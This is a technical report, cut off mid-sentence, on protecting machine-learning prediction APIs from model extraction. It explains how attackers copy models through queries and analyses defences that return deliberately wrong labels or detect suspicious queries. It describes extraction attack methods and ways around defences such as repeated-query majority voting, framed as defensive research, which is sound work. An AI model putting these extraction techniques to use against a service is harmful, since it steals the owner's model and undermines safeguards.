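# Defending a model API against extraction with deliberately wrong labels and near-duplicate query detection

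## How a model is copied through its API, and where a defender can act

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its parameters or training data, which the owner keeps secret. Companies sell this kind of access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program submits an input, such as a photograph, and gets back a prediction, usually for a small fee per query. Each input and its prediction form a labelled example, and an attacker who collects enough of these can train a new model on them.

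Some defences exploit the attacker's reliance on the model's answers. The owner deliberately returns wrong labels for a fraction of the queries, so that the copy learns mistakes or a pattern by which the owner can later recognise it. The owner also tries to detect near-duplicate queries, which are inputs so similar that a user would expect the same answer. Many attacks produce them, and an attacker can use them to find out which labels are false.

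In 2005, Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers by querying them, and in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that commercial prediction services were vulnerable to the same kind of theft. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers, lists eleven alternatives to "substitute model" for the model the attacker ends up with, including surrogate, clone, knockoff and student. This report uses "copy" for all of these and "protected model" for the model behind the API.

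According to the same survey, people copy models mainly to avoid the owner's fees and daily limits or to get a model whose internals they can inspect. They typically use those internals to craft adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them) that also fool the original. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds that a copy makes it easier to recover the private data behind the original. Most of the experiments concern small image classifiers, but in 2026 AI companies reported extraction campaigns against their language models.

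### The attack, step by step

The attacker collects inputs, sends them to the API, stores each input with the answer it received, and trains the copy on the stored pairs. The last step is ordinary supervised learning, with the API's answers as labels instead of the usual human annotations.

In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran this attack against a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes. Their attacker had no CIFAR-10 photographs, only 120,000 shrunken images from the large public collection ImageNet, with the annotations removed. In the smallest experiment, it was limited to 10,000 queries. It set aside 2,000 of them for checking the copy during training and used 1,000 on images picked at random. After training a first rough copy on the answers, it ran that copy over the rest of the pool, which required no queries, and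 used the results to pick the next batch. It could pick, for instance, the images on which the copy was least certain, or those whose predictions were farthest from those of any image already queried. It then retrained the copy from scratch and repeated the cycle ten times.

The finished copy gave the same label as the protected model on 64.20% of CIFAR-10's test images. With 30,000 queries the figure rose to 78.26%, and with the whole pool to 84.99%. When the attacker sent 100,000 images of random noise instead, it got 10.62%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The careful selection mattered less than one might expect: at 10,000 queries, picking images purely at random reached 63.75%. (On a set of traffic signs the best strategy gained about five points over random choice.)

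These results came from hard labels, answers that name only the most probable class. Many APIs return soft labels, which give a probability for every class. If an attacker submits a picture of a wolf, the hard label might be "dog", while the soft label might be 0.70 dog, 0.15 cat, 0.08 deer and small amounts for the other seven classes. The soft label therefore also shows the attacker how the protected model relates its classes to one another. With soft labels, the same 10,000 queries gave Pal and colleagues 77.29% agreement, almost as much as they got from 30,000 hard labels. Withholding the probabilities is worth doing because it roughly triples the number of queries the attacker needs on this dataset, but the attack still works.

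Pal and colleagues use "agreement" for what is more often called fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same label as the protected model, whether or not that label is right. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true label. Fidelity can vary while accuracy stays the same. For example, both models might label 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. If they make the same mistakes on the same 100 images, fidelity is 100%. If they fail on two separate sets of 100 images, they disagree on 200 and fidelity is 80%. Accuracy matters to an attacker who wants a free substitute for the service, while fidelity is more useful to one who wants adversarial examples that transfer to the original.

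An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can send, limited by fees, rate limits or fear of detection. An out-of-distribution query is an input unlike the protected model's training data. Researchers use that term loosely. In the ImageNet attack, for example, some of the attacker's images closely resembled the secret training data, because ImageNet contains many dogs and ships, and others did not resemble it at all.

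### Where the queries come from

The simplest source of queries is a set of natural images from another dataset. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, made this the standard attack. Their attacker samples images from a public collection up to a budget of B queries, pairs each with the soft label the API returns, and trains a copy on the resulting "transfer set". The copy can have a different architecture from the original. They estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API could cost as little as $30. The attacker needs little knowledge: in the version that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) analyses, the attacker does not know what the API is for or what its classes mean. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two extraction attacks, the other being plain training on returned probabilities.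 The attack is awkward for a defender because the queries are all different photographs and near-duplicates are not needed. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) assumes an attacker who fixes the whole query set in advance and sends it in random order to pass for honest traffic.

Jacobian-based augmentation starts instead from a few real samples of the kind the protected model classifies. The attacker trains a rough copy on them, then computes the copy's Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how each output changes with each pixel. Each image x with label y yields a new image, x' = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x), where F_y is the copy's output for class y and λ is a small step. The attacker queries the new images, retrains and repeats. In the basic version the collection doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new queries probe the protected model's decision boundary,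 the surface in input space where its label changes. The method works well for crafting adversarial examples but produces rather poor copies. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that these copies classify much less accurately than those from other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the method has succeeded only on small datasets. Each new query is also a near-duplicate, because it is an earlier query plus a change that a person can hardly notice.

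Data-free attacks use no real images. The attacker trains a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images on which the copy and the protected model disagree, because the copy learns most from those. Training the generator requires derivatives of the protected model's output, which the API does not supply. The best-known attacks, MAZE and DFME, estimate these derivatives by querying an image along with slightly shifted versions of it, which are near-duplicates. A data-free attack built for hard labels, such as DFMS-HL, does not need to send the shifted versions, because a tiny shift seldom changes the top label and so gives the attacker little information. Both kinds of data-free attack need far more queries than Knockoff Nets, which takes thousands, while DFME takes about 20 million.

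Which detectors can catch an extraction attack depends largely on where its queries come from. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures how far each query lies from the nearest earlier query with the same predicted class, and raises an alarm when those distances stop following a bell curve. When Pal and colleagues tested it, PRADA stopped a Jacobian-based attack after 210 to 710 queries, depending on the dataset, but failed to detect their own attack, which used 30,000 natural images. Similarly, the comparison table in *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for queries too close to earlier ones, as covering perturbed and generated queries but not natural images. An owner who watches only for near-duplicates is therefore open to attacks that use natural images, which are the easiest to mount. Detecting those attacks requires checking whether the content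 of the queries belongs to the service's domain.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) think the threat of model extraction is often exaggerated, partly on grounds of cost. Labelling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 would cost about $2,400 on a commercial annotation service, so a data-free attack with 20 million queries saves money only if the API charges less than $0.00012 per query. An attacker who already holds 3,000 images of the right kind and only needs labels breaks even at 80 cents per query. In their experiments, the attacker's existing data mattered more than any policy for choosing queries, which agrees with the small gain from query selection that Pal and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

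By the same arithmetic, the 120,000-query attack on CIFAR-10 pays off only below two cents per query, and it produces an imperfect copy. But CIFAR-10 favours the sceptics, because its pictures are free to collect and anyone can label them. Extraction can easily pay off where labels come from radiologists, or where the API is as cheap as the one in the $30 estimate. An owner should do this calculation before building any defence.

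### Where a defender can act

The owner can intervene at three points, the first of which is before the API answers. A detector can judge each query by itself, for example by checking whether it is out-of-distribution, or compare it with a stored history of earlier queries, which is called stateful detection. After an alarm, the owner may refuse the query or suspend the account. One scheme in Oliynyk and colleagues' survey makes the client solve a computational puzzle before each answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the client's queries reveal more about the model.

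The owner can next act on the answer itself, returning less information by dropping or rounding the probabilities. The owner can also perturb the probabilities so that a copy trained on them learns incorrectly. Perturbation often leaves the top class unchanged, which protects honest users who want only the label but has no effect on an attacker who reads only the label. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, none of the five defences that change the answer supports an API with hard labels, whereas all six detectors do. When the API returns only a label, the owner can change the answer only by relabelling, which means returning a class other than the one the protected model predicted. The relabelling rate is the fraction of queries relabelled.

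After the theft, the owner can still try to prove ownership of a suspect model. The evidence can be a watermark, which is a behaviour the owner planted for this purpose, or a fingerprint, which is a behaviour the protected model already had and that copies inherit. Deliberately wrong labels can also help prove ownership. DAWN, a scheme proposed by Szyller and colleagues, gives wrong answers to a small number of queries and keeps a record of them. A model that later repeats those wrong answers very probably learned them from the API.

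The same technique can work at more than one of these points, so labels such as "active" need care. In the most common usage, followed by Yao and colleagues, a defence is active if it perturbs the output and passive if it monitors queries. Oliynyk and colleagues instead divide defences into reactive methods, which establish that an attack is happening or has happened, and proactive ones, which try to make the stolen model worse. DAWN is reactive by this definition because it aims to prove that an attack happened, but it would be active by the first because it returns false answers. A system that relabels only after a detector fires fits both categories. It is safer to classify a defence by whether it can change an honest user's answer.

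### Three aims that pull against each other

A defender who returns wrong labels wants them to degrade the copied model or mark it, while honest users still get correct answers and the attacker can't tell which labels are wrong.

The first two conflict because honest customers receive far more of the wrong labels than a thief does. If 5% of all answers are relabelled, a thief who sends 10,000 queries receives 500 wrong labels, while honest customers who send a million receive 50,000. Those 500 may not be enough to spoil the copy, because training tolerates a fair amount of random error. Marking a copy takes fewer wrong labels, since a few memorised errors can identify the copy without noticeably harming it. But then the thief keeps a working model, and the owner has to find it. To protect honest customers, the owner can give wrong labels only to suspicious queries, but the defence is then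 only as good as its detector. Shafran and colleagues point out that if the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as the honest ones, no defence can stop the extraction without also corrupting answers that honest users need. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still lists the balance between protection and usefulness among the field's unsolved problems.

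Keeping the false answers secret makes both of the other aims harder. An attacker who can identify them will delete them and train on the rest, losing only part of the query budget. The easiest way to find them is to send the same query twice. If the API draws its errors afresh for each query, two copies of one photograph will sometimes get different labels, and a majority vote over several repeats recovers the true one. Yan and colleagues used repeated queries in this way against a defence that added random noise near the decision boundary, and they closely approximated the original outputs. The owner can respond by always giving the same photograph the same wrong label. But the attacker can then change one pixel and ask again, so every near-duplicate must get that wrong label too. An honest user who retakes a photograph because the first answer looked wrong will then get the same wrong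 answer again.

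## How many random wrong labels it takes to spoil a copy

The simplest relabelling scheme needs no detector. The API relabels every query with the same fixed probability ρ, whoever sends it, so ρ is also the relabelling rate. Angluin and Laird introduced this process to learning theory in 1988 as random classification noise. Later results give a fairly exact count of the extra queries the attacker needs for an equally good copy.

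### Two classes

Suppose the API answers only "fraud" or "not fraud" and flips each answer at random with probability ρ. The attacker judges a candidate copy by how often it disagrees with the API's answers. Suppose the candidate differs from the protected model on a fraction r of inputs. It disagrees with the API either when it is wrong and the API returns the model's label, which has probability r(1 − ρ), or when it is right and the API flips the label, which has probability (1 − r)ρ. The expected disagreement rate is the sum, ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r.

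Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this sum rises with r whenever ρ is below one half, so the better of two candidates still has the lower expected disagreement. Take a perfect copy and one that is wrong on 10% of inputs. They disagree with honest answers 0% and 10% of the time. The expected rates become 20% and 26% at ρ = 0.2, and 40% and 42% at ρ = 0.4. Flipping multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ρ, which narrows it but doesn't reverse the order while ρ is below one half.

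The random error in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many answers. Random wrong labels multiply the gap by 1 − 2ρ, so the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². That is about 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1, 2.8 times at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4.

The full statement covers an attacker who chooses from a finite set H of candidate models that includes the protected model. If the attacker picks the candidate that disagrees least with m answers, its true error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

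m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²).

This many labels are enough, and *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) largely rules out a cleverer attack that needs fewer. It proves a lower bound containing the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so no training method avoids that factor in the worst case. The bound concerns learners that receive quantum states, but it also applies to ordinary learners because measuring such a state gives an ordinary noisy example.

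Keeping ρ secret does not help the owner. On average, a perfect copy disagrees with a fraction ρ of the answers, so the attacker can estimate ρ from the lowest disagreement rate among candidate copies. Diochnos describes a procedure in which the attacker guesses an upper limit on ρ of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time until the data support the guess. The number of extra labels this takes grows at roughly the same rate as the number needed for the attack itself.

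Giving repeated queries the same answer does not help either, because the calculation above already assumes a fresh input for every query.

### More than two classes

Random flipping is a weaker defense when there are more classes. Suppose the API has k classes and spreads its wrong labels evenly over the other k − 1. The right label then comes back with probability 1 − ρ and each wrong label with probability ρ/(k − 1). The right label remains the most common answer until these probabilities are equal, at ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten classes. With ten classes and ρ = 0.5, a picture of a dog gets the label "dog" half the time and each of the nine other labels less than 6% of the time.

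Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this threshold, a suitable neural network trained on enough noisy labels becomes as accurate as the best possible classifier, without any special treatment of the noise. They also trained ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with increasing rates of wrong labels, and accuracy fell very slowly until the rate came close to 0.9.

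The price in queries depends on the gap σ between the probability of the right label and that of the likeliest wrong one. With evenly spread errors, σ = 1 − ρk/(k − 1), which for two classes is the familiar 1 − 2ρ. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*, give a bound for linear classifiers in which the number of labels grows as 1/σ. They count errors against the noisy labels. Counting lost fidelity instead brings in a second factor of σ, so the growth is 1/σ², as with two classes. The bound then gives these multipliers:

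| Relabelling rate ρ | Queries needed, two classes | Queries needed, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.05 | 1.23 times | 1.12 times |
| 0.1 | 1.56 times | 1.27 times |
| 0.2 | 2.78 times | 1.65 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 3.24 times |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 5.06 times |

All of this depends on spreading the errors evenly. When Priebe and colleagues always replaced a label with the next class in the list, the threshold on the same ten-class datasets fell from 0.9 to 0.5, because all the errors for a class then went to the same wrong label. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that some uneven patterns make learning computationally hard. With three classes and a gap of at least 0.1, there is a pattern for which a broad family of algorithms that work from averages over the data cannot efficiently find the best linear classifier, even if they know the pattern.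 In these hard patterns, the mix of labels the API returns for one class is exactly a blend of the mixes it returns for the others. Evenly spread errors below the threshold never have that property, so the theorem offers no protection to an owner who flips labels uniformly.

### What the theory assumes

The owner can satisfy one assumption exactly, by flipping labels independently of each other and of the input. The other assumptions depend on the attacker. The queries should come from the distribution on which the attacker will use the copy, but someone who copies a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet pictures violates this assumption. The set of candidate models should contain the protected model, but a copy often has a different architecture. The attacker must also be able to find the candidate that disagrees least with the labels. This search can be computationally hard, and Diochnos gives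 the example of rules of the form "answer yes if all of these features are present". The theorem by Priebe and colleagues applies in the limit of unlimited data, to a network whose estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones.

Neural networks depart from the theory mainly because they memorise. A large network trained on 10,000 answers can fit all of them, including the wrong ones. Good and bad copies then both have zero disagreement with those answers, so disagreement can no longer be used to rank the candidates.

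An attacker can recover the ranking by holding some answers out of training. The network has not memorised these answers, so the formula for expected disagreement applies, and the version that agrees with them most often is still probably the best copy. Pal and colleagues' attacker already set aside 2,000 of its 10,000 queries to check the copy. If some of the held-out labels are wrong, the check needs more answers to be equally reliable.

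### Extracting a linear classifier despite the flips

Linear classifiers come much closer to the theory. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) extracted halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that label an input +1 or −1 depending on which side of a flat boundary it falls. A vector w of length one, perpendicular to the boundary, describes the whole model. The attacker could make up any input and received only its label. The attack ended when the copy's vector was within a chosen distance of w.

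On a dataset of digits with 64 features, the attacker came within 0.0001 of the true vector after 900 queries to an API that returned correct labels. This cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time, $0.0001 per query. When the API flipped 40% of its answers, the attack took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. The ratio is about 40, more than the 25 in the table, but the two attacks used different algorithms. The noise-free algorithm keeps only halfspaces that fit every answer so far, so a single wrong answer could eliminate the right one. The noise-tolerant algorithm also needed the flip rate ρ in advance. The ratio of 40 therefore reflects the change of algorithm as well as the wrong labels.

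Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a general argument against flipping labels at a constant rate ρ. If ρ is below one half, an attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. An attack that needs q unaltered answers then needs at most about 8 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many noisy ones, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If ρ is one half or more, the API is wrong at least half the time and is useless to customers. With many classes, a majority vote can succeed even when ρ is above one half, if the wrong answers are spread across many of them.

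They conclude that the flipping probability should depend on the input and should reach one half or more for some inputs, so that a majority vote on those inputs can't reliably recover the correct label. They tested an existing scheme of this kind, by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which answers each query with a new halfspace drawn at random from a distribution around the trained one. Nearly all the draws agree on inputs far from the boundary, but the answer is almost random for inputs close to it. Efficient attacks send most of their queries close to the boundary, because those answers narrow down its position fastest. Both of the attacks described above failed against this scheme.

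A cruder attack still worked. The attacker sends points drawn evenly from all directions, multiplies each point by the +1 or −1 it receives, and averages the results. The multiplication reverses points on the negative side, so the average lies along w, and the random labels near the boundary largely cancel out. Getting within about 0.1 of the true vector took no more than 10,000 queries, or one dollar. Getting within 0.001 took about ten million, or $1,000. Uniform flipping at 40% had allowed a copy ten times more precise for $3.65. Placing the errors near the boundary therefore made a precise copy far more expensive, but a rough one stayed cheap.

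### Neural networks trained on wrong labels

Most of the evidence on neural networks comes from research on training with badly annotated data rather than model theft. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 89% of the labels were wrong in the MNIST experiment and 82% in the CIFAR-10 one.

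These figures overstate how many wrong labels it takes to spoil an attacker's copy. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and added wrong ones, so their CIFAR-10 network trained on eleven times as many labels as a clean training set would contain. An attacker with a fixed budget loses a correct answer each time the API flips one, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones.

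The results on dataset size are more useful here because we can check the theory against them. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, a factor of 23. The gap σ is 1/11 in the first case and 1/51 in the second, so the inverse-square rule predicts a factor of 21.5. The match is surprisingly close, given that the network violates several of the theorem's assumptions, but the comparison uses only one simple dataset and far heavier noise than any API would use.

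Rolnick and colleagues also varied the images that carried the random labels. When these came from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped only half as much as when they came from CIFAR-10. Random labels on pure visual noise did no measurable harm. Wrong labels do the most damage on images similar to those the attacker will use the copy on, which matters for an owner who hopes to spoil a copy by mislabelling out-of-distribution queries.

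Later work made training more tolerant of noise. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) reports experiments on CIFAR-100 in which random labels replaced 40% of the training labels. Ordinary training began to fit the wrong labels in its later stages. The proposed method avoided this and reached a test error of 25.73%, compared with 38.66% for an earlier method that also used 1,000 correctly labelled images. An attacker can use such methods unchanged, because an API that flips labels uniformly produces almost exactly the kind of noise they are designed to handle.

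### Flipping 10% of a graph network's answers

More recently, *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested random flipping against extraction itself, with very small query budgets. The attacks targeted graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as products linked because people buy them together. The attacker has data from the same source as the protected model's training data and receives only hard labels.

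The attack needs few queries because the attacker builds most of the copy without the API. The attacker first obtains an encoder, the part of the network that turns each node and its connections into a list of numbers. An encoder with random weights works well enough for large graphs, but for small graphs the attacker trains one on the unlabelled data. The attacker then groups the nodes into as many clusters as there are queries available, queries the API about the node nearest the centre of each cluster, and trains a small classifier on the answers.

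Podhajski and colleagues compared an API that returned its model's answers unchanged with one that flipped each answer with probability 10%, using 100 queries per attack. The table gives accuracy on the true labels, averaged over three runs. The column for the API's flipped answers is 90% of the protected model's accuracy, which ignores the few flips that correct a mistake.

| Dataset | Protected model | API's answers after flipping | Copy from honest answers | Copy from flipped answers |
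|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | about 85% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| CS | 93.9% | about 85% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Physics | 96.0% | about 86% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Photo | 93.0% | about 84% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | about 65% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

The copies lost 2.4 points on average, while the API's own answers lost about nine. On Physics, the copy was more accurate than the API. Training averages over many answers, so scattered errors partly cancel, but an honest user who reads one answer gets the full error.

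Fidelity fell further than accuracy on four of the five datasets, dropping from 92.7% to 84.1% on Physics, for example. Most of that drop probably comes from how fidelity was scored, so accuracy is the safer measure of harm to the copy. If Podhajski and colleagues compared the copy with the API's flipped answers rather than the protected model's real predictions, even an unharmed copy would lose about a tenth of its score. On Physics, that would lower fidelity to about 83.4%, close to the reported figure. WikiCS does not fit this explanation, since its fidelity barely changed.

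Flipping did more harm to a simpler attack that trained the whole network, including the encoder, on 100 randomly chosen answers. Wrong answers do more damage when an attacker must learn everything from a few answers. The copy's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 28.6% on Reddit and from 81.2% to 68.1% on Photo, but hardly changed on the other three datasets.

Podhajski and colleagues also ran attacks with only ten queries on three citation networks. At a 10% rate, such an attack would receive one wrong label on average, and about a third of attacks would receive none. On the Pubmed network, the copy's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%. On Cora, copies made from flipped answers averaged 61.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points over three runs, which is too much variation to measure the effect of flipping precisely.

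### What an owner gets for the wrong answers

Uniform flipping makes a copy more expensive, but only slightly at rates that customers might tolerate. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a copy of a commercial API would cost $30. At ρ = 0.05, that rises to about $37 by the two-class formula, and by less with more classes. At this rate, every customer gets deliberately wrong answers to about one query in twenty.

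Withholding the probabilities roughly tripled the queries Pal and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10, and it is a better tradeoff than flipping labels because every label stays correct. To triple the queries again by uniform flipping, the owner of a ten-class API would have to give the wrong label in about 38% of all answers. With two classes, the rate would be about 21%.

An attacker who cannot buy more queries, for example because of a daily limit, ends up with a worse copy. But flipping 5% of a ten-class API's answers hurts the copy only about as much as cutting the attacker's budget from 10,000 queries to 8,900, which the owner could do by lowering the limit. DAWN can use a far lower rate of wrong labels because it only marks the copy. To spoil the copy at a rate customers will accept, the owner has to choose which queries get wrong labels and which wrong class to return, so that each wrong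 label does more damage than a random one.

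## Choosing which queries get a wrong answer, and which wrong answer

The best answers to falsify are those that attackers need and honest customers seldom ask for. Researchers disagree about which those are. Some defences falsify answers close to the decision boundary, and others falsify answers to out-of-distribution queries. A more recent defence mainly falsifies answers for the most typical members of each class.

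### Answers close to the decision boundary

An attacker who can make up inputs often finds the boundary by line search. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Each query halves the segment left to search, so ten queries locate the crossing point to within a thousandth of the original distance. Honest customers do not search this way, and most of their inputs lie further from the boundary.

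*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to protect models with two classes. It returns the model's real label for most queries, but applies randomised response to any query within Δ of the boundary. Randomised response is a survey method from the 1960s for embarrassing yes-or-no questions. Each person secretly draws a card that tells them to answer truthfully or to give the opposite answer, so no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it. Similarly, for queries near the boundary, the API returns the real label with probability p and the opposite label with probability 1 − p.

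A privacy parameter ε determines p. Take any two queries in the zone near the boundary, together with the answers the API gave. From those answers an attacker can work out the odds that the two real labels are the same. Zheng and colleagues require these odds to stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε, which for ε = 0.01 means no better than 1.01 to 1. Suppose the two answers match. The real labels also match if the API kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². They differ if it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of the two equal to e^ε and solving gives the probability of a flip:

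ρ = 1 − p = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.64 the API flips 22% of the answers in the zone, and at ε = 0.01 it flips 46%.

Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker cannot then find the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. Their definition is weaker than that, because it limits what two answers reveal, and an attacker can combine thousands. The flip probability stays below one half, so by the two-class formula for random flips the attacker merely needs more queries, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which here comes to roughly 2/ε. That is about 200 times as many queries inside the zone at ε = 0.01, but only about three times as many at ε = 0.64. (BDPL stores its randomised answers, so sending the identical query again does not help.)

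A neural network has no simple formula for its boundary, so the API has to test whether a query lies near it. It shifts the query by Δ up and down along each feature and runs the model on every shifted version. If any version gets a different label from the original query, the boundary lies within Δ. When distance means the sum of the changes to all features, and the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, the test finds every query in the zone. With ordinary straight-line distance, it can miss queries where the boundary runs diagonally to the features. The test takes two extra runs of the model per feature, which is 226 per query for a table with 113 columns and would be 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values.

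Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on two public tables. One lists 8,124 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and the other records whether each of 48,842 adults earned more than $50,000 a year. On each table they protected a linear classifier and a small neural network, then attacked them with up to 20,000 line-search queries. They scaled all features to between −1 and 1 and set Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01. Fidelity on queries near the boundary was up to 12 points lower than without the defence. The width of the zone mattered more than the flip rate. Raising the rate from 22% to 46% lowered fidelity by at most four points.

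Fidelity also levelled off, usually before 5,000 queries, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a permanent limit. But an attacker who needs 200 times as many queries would make little visible progress within 20,000, so the experiment can't distinguish a permanent limit from very slow improvement.

On the mushroom data, BDPL was also compared with uniform flipping, at a flipping rate that produced copies of about the same overall fidelity. Near the boundary, the copies made under BDPL were five to seven points worse than those made under uniform flipping. Concentrating the errors near the boundary therefore helps against an attacker who searches for it. Knockoff Nets sends ordinary photographs, which land near the boundary only by chance, so BDPL might falsify few of its answers.

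### Out-of-distribution queries

Attackers who use photographs usually lack the owner's training data and have to query with other images. Kariyappa and Qureshi based a defence on this limitation in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2020). They use y_max, the highest probability the protected model gives to any class, to judge whether a query is out-of-distribution. Classifiers tend to be more confident on inputs like their training data than on others. To widen this difference, the owner also uses outlier exposure, which trains the protected model to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images.

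The API then combines two models. One is the protected model f, and the other is a model g that the owner has trained to be wrong. For a query x, it returns

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here τ is the confidence threshold and ν controls how sharply the API moves from one model to the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the formula almost a switch. If y_max is 0.01 above the threshold, the wrong model contributes about 0.005% of the answer, and if it is 0.01 below, it contributes about 99.995%. Raising τ gives wrong answers to more attack queries, but also to more queries from honest customers.

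They protected classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17 (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). They tested the defence against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries and against Jacobian-based augmentation starting from 150 seed images. At settings that lowered accuracy for honest users by less than half a percentage point, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40%. The most striking result was on Flowers-17, where the protected model was 98.2% accurate. A Knockoff Nets copy reached only 14.3% at a threshold that lowered accuracy for honest users by about seven points. With the same loss of accuracy for honest users, the copy reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts the probabilities.

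The method was much less effective in later tests. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own defence. Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.4% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 80.8% to 77.1% on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. It worked better against a Jacobian-based attack on CUB-200, lowering accuracy from 64.2% to 36.2%.

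The threshold probably explains much of this difference. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.3 to spare honest users, and a ten-class model seldom gives its top class less than 30%. The queries may also have looked familiar to the model, since their attacker used ImageNet photographs against the bird classifier and ImageNet contains dozens of bird species. The 14.3% on Flowers-17 is therefore better read as showing what the defence can do when the owner accepts much worse answers for honest users and the attacker's images are a poor match.

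Confidence is also an imperfect signal, because models are often very sure of the slightly altered images that Jacobian-based attacks produce. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks*, address this in a system called AMAO. A classifier first computes a raw score z_i for each class i, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. AMAO divides every logit by a temperature T before the conversion:

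probability of class i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_k e^(z_k/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and can change which of two queries gets the higher top probability. Suppose an honest photograph gets a logit of 12 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes, while an attack query gets 6 for dog and 0 for everything else. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.95 for the honest photograph and 0.98 for the attack query, so a confidence threshold between them would flag the honest photograph. At T = 5 they are 0.44 and 0.27. The order reverses because a higher temperature gives more weight to the winning class's lead over all the others and less to a single close runner-up.

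The owner chooses T and the threshold using about 100 example queries from a known attack. Jiang and colleagues found that values tuned on one attack also worked well on the others they tried. Once a user has sent enough queries for a reliable score (more than 50, for instance), AMAO scores them by the share of their queries that fall below the threshold. Only users with a high score receive false answers. This protects an honest customer who occasionally sends an odd picture. Adaptive Misinformation lacks this protection because it judges each query separately.

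MisGUIDE, a 2024 defence against data-free attacks, keeps the general scheme but uses a separate vision transformer (a type of image-recognition network) to detect out-of-distribution queries. It falsifies its answers to those queries only with a certain probability.

### Typical members of each class

Chen and colleagues' defence, QUEEN, starts from almost the opposite idea to BDPL. They ranked the training images in each MNIST class by how close their features were to the class average, then trained new models on 500 images per class from a single quarter of the ranking. Models trained on the most central quarter were clearly more accurate than models trained on the outermost one. Chen and colleagues concluded that answers about typical images are the most worth protecting.

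QUEEN measures how much of this central material a user has already obtained. A small extra network reduces the protected model's activations for each image to a point on a plane, and the owner trains it so that images of the same class land close together. For each class the owner records the average point c and the average distance d of the training images from it. The circle of radius d around c is the sensitive region. A query that lands at a point z has the sensitivity

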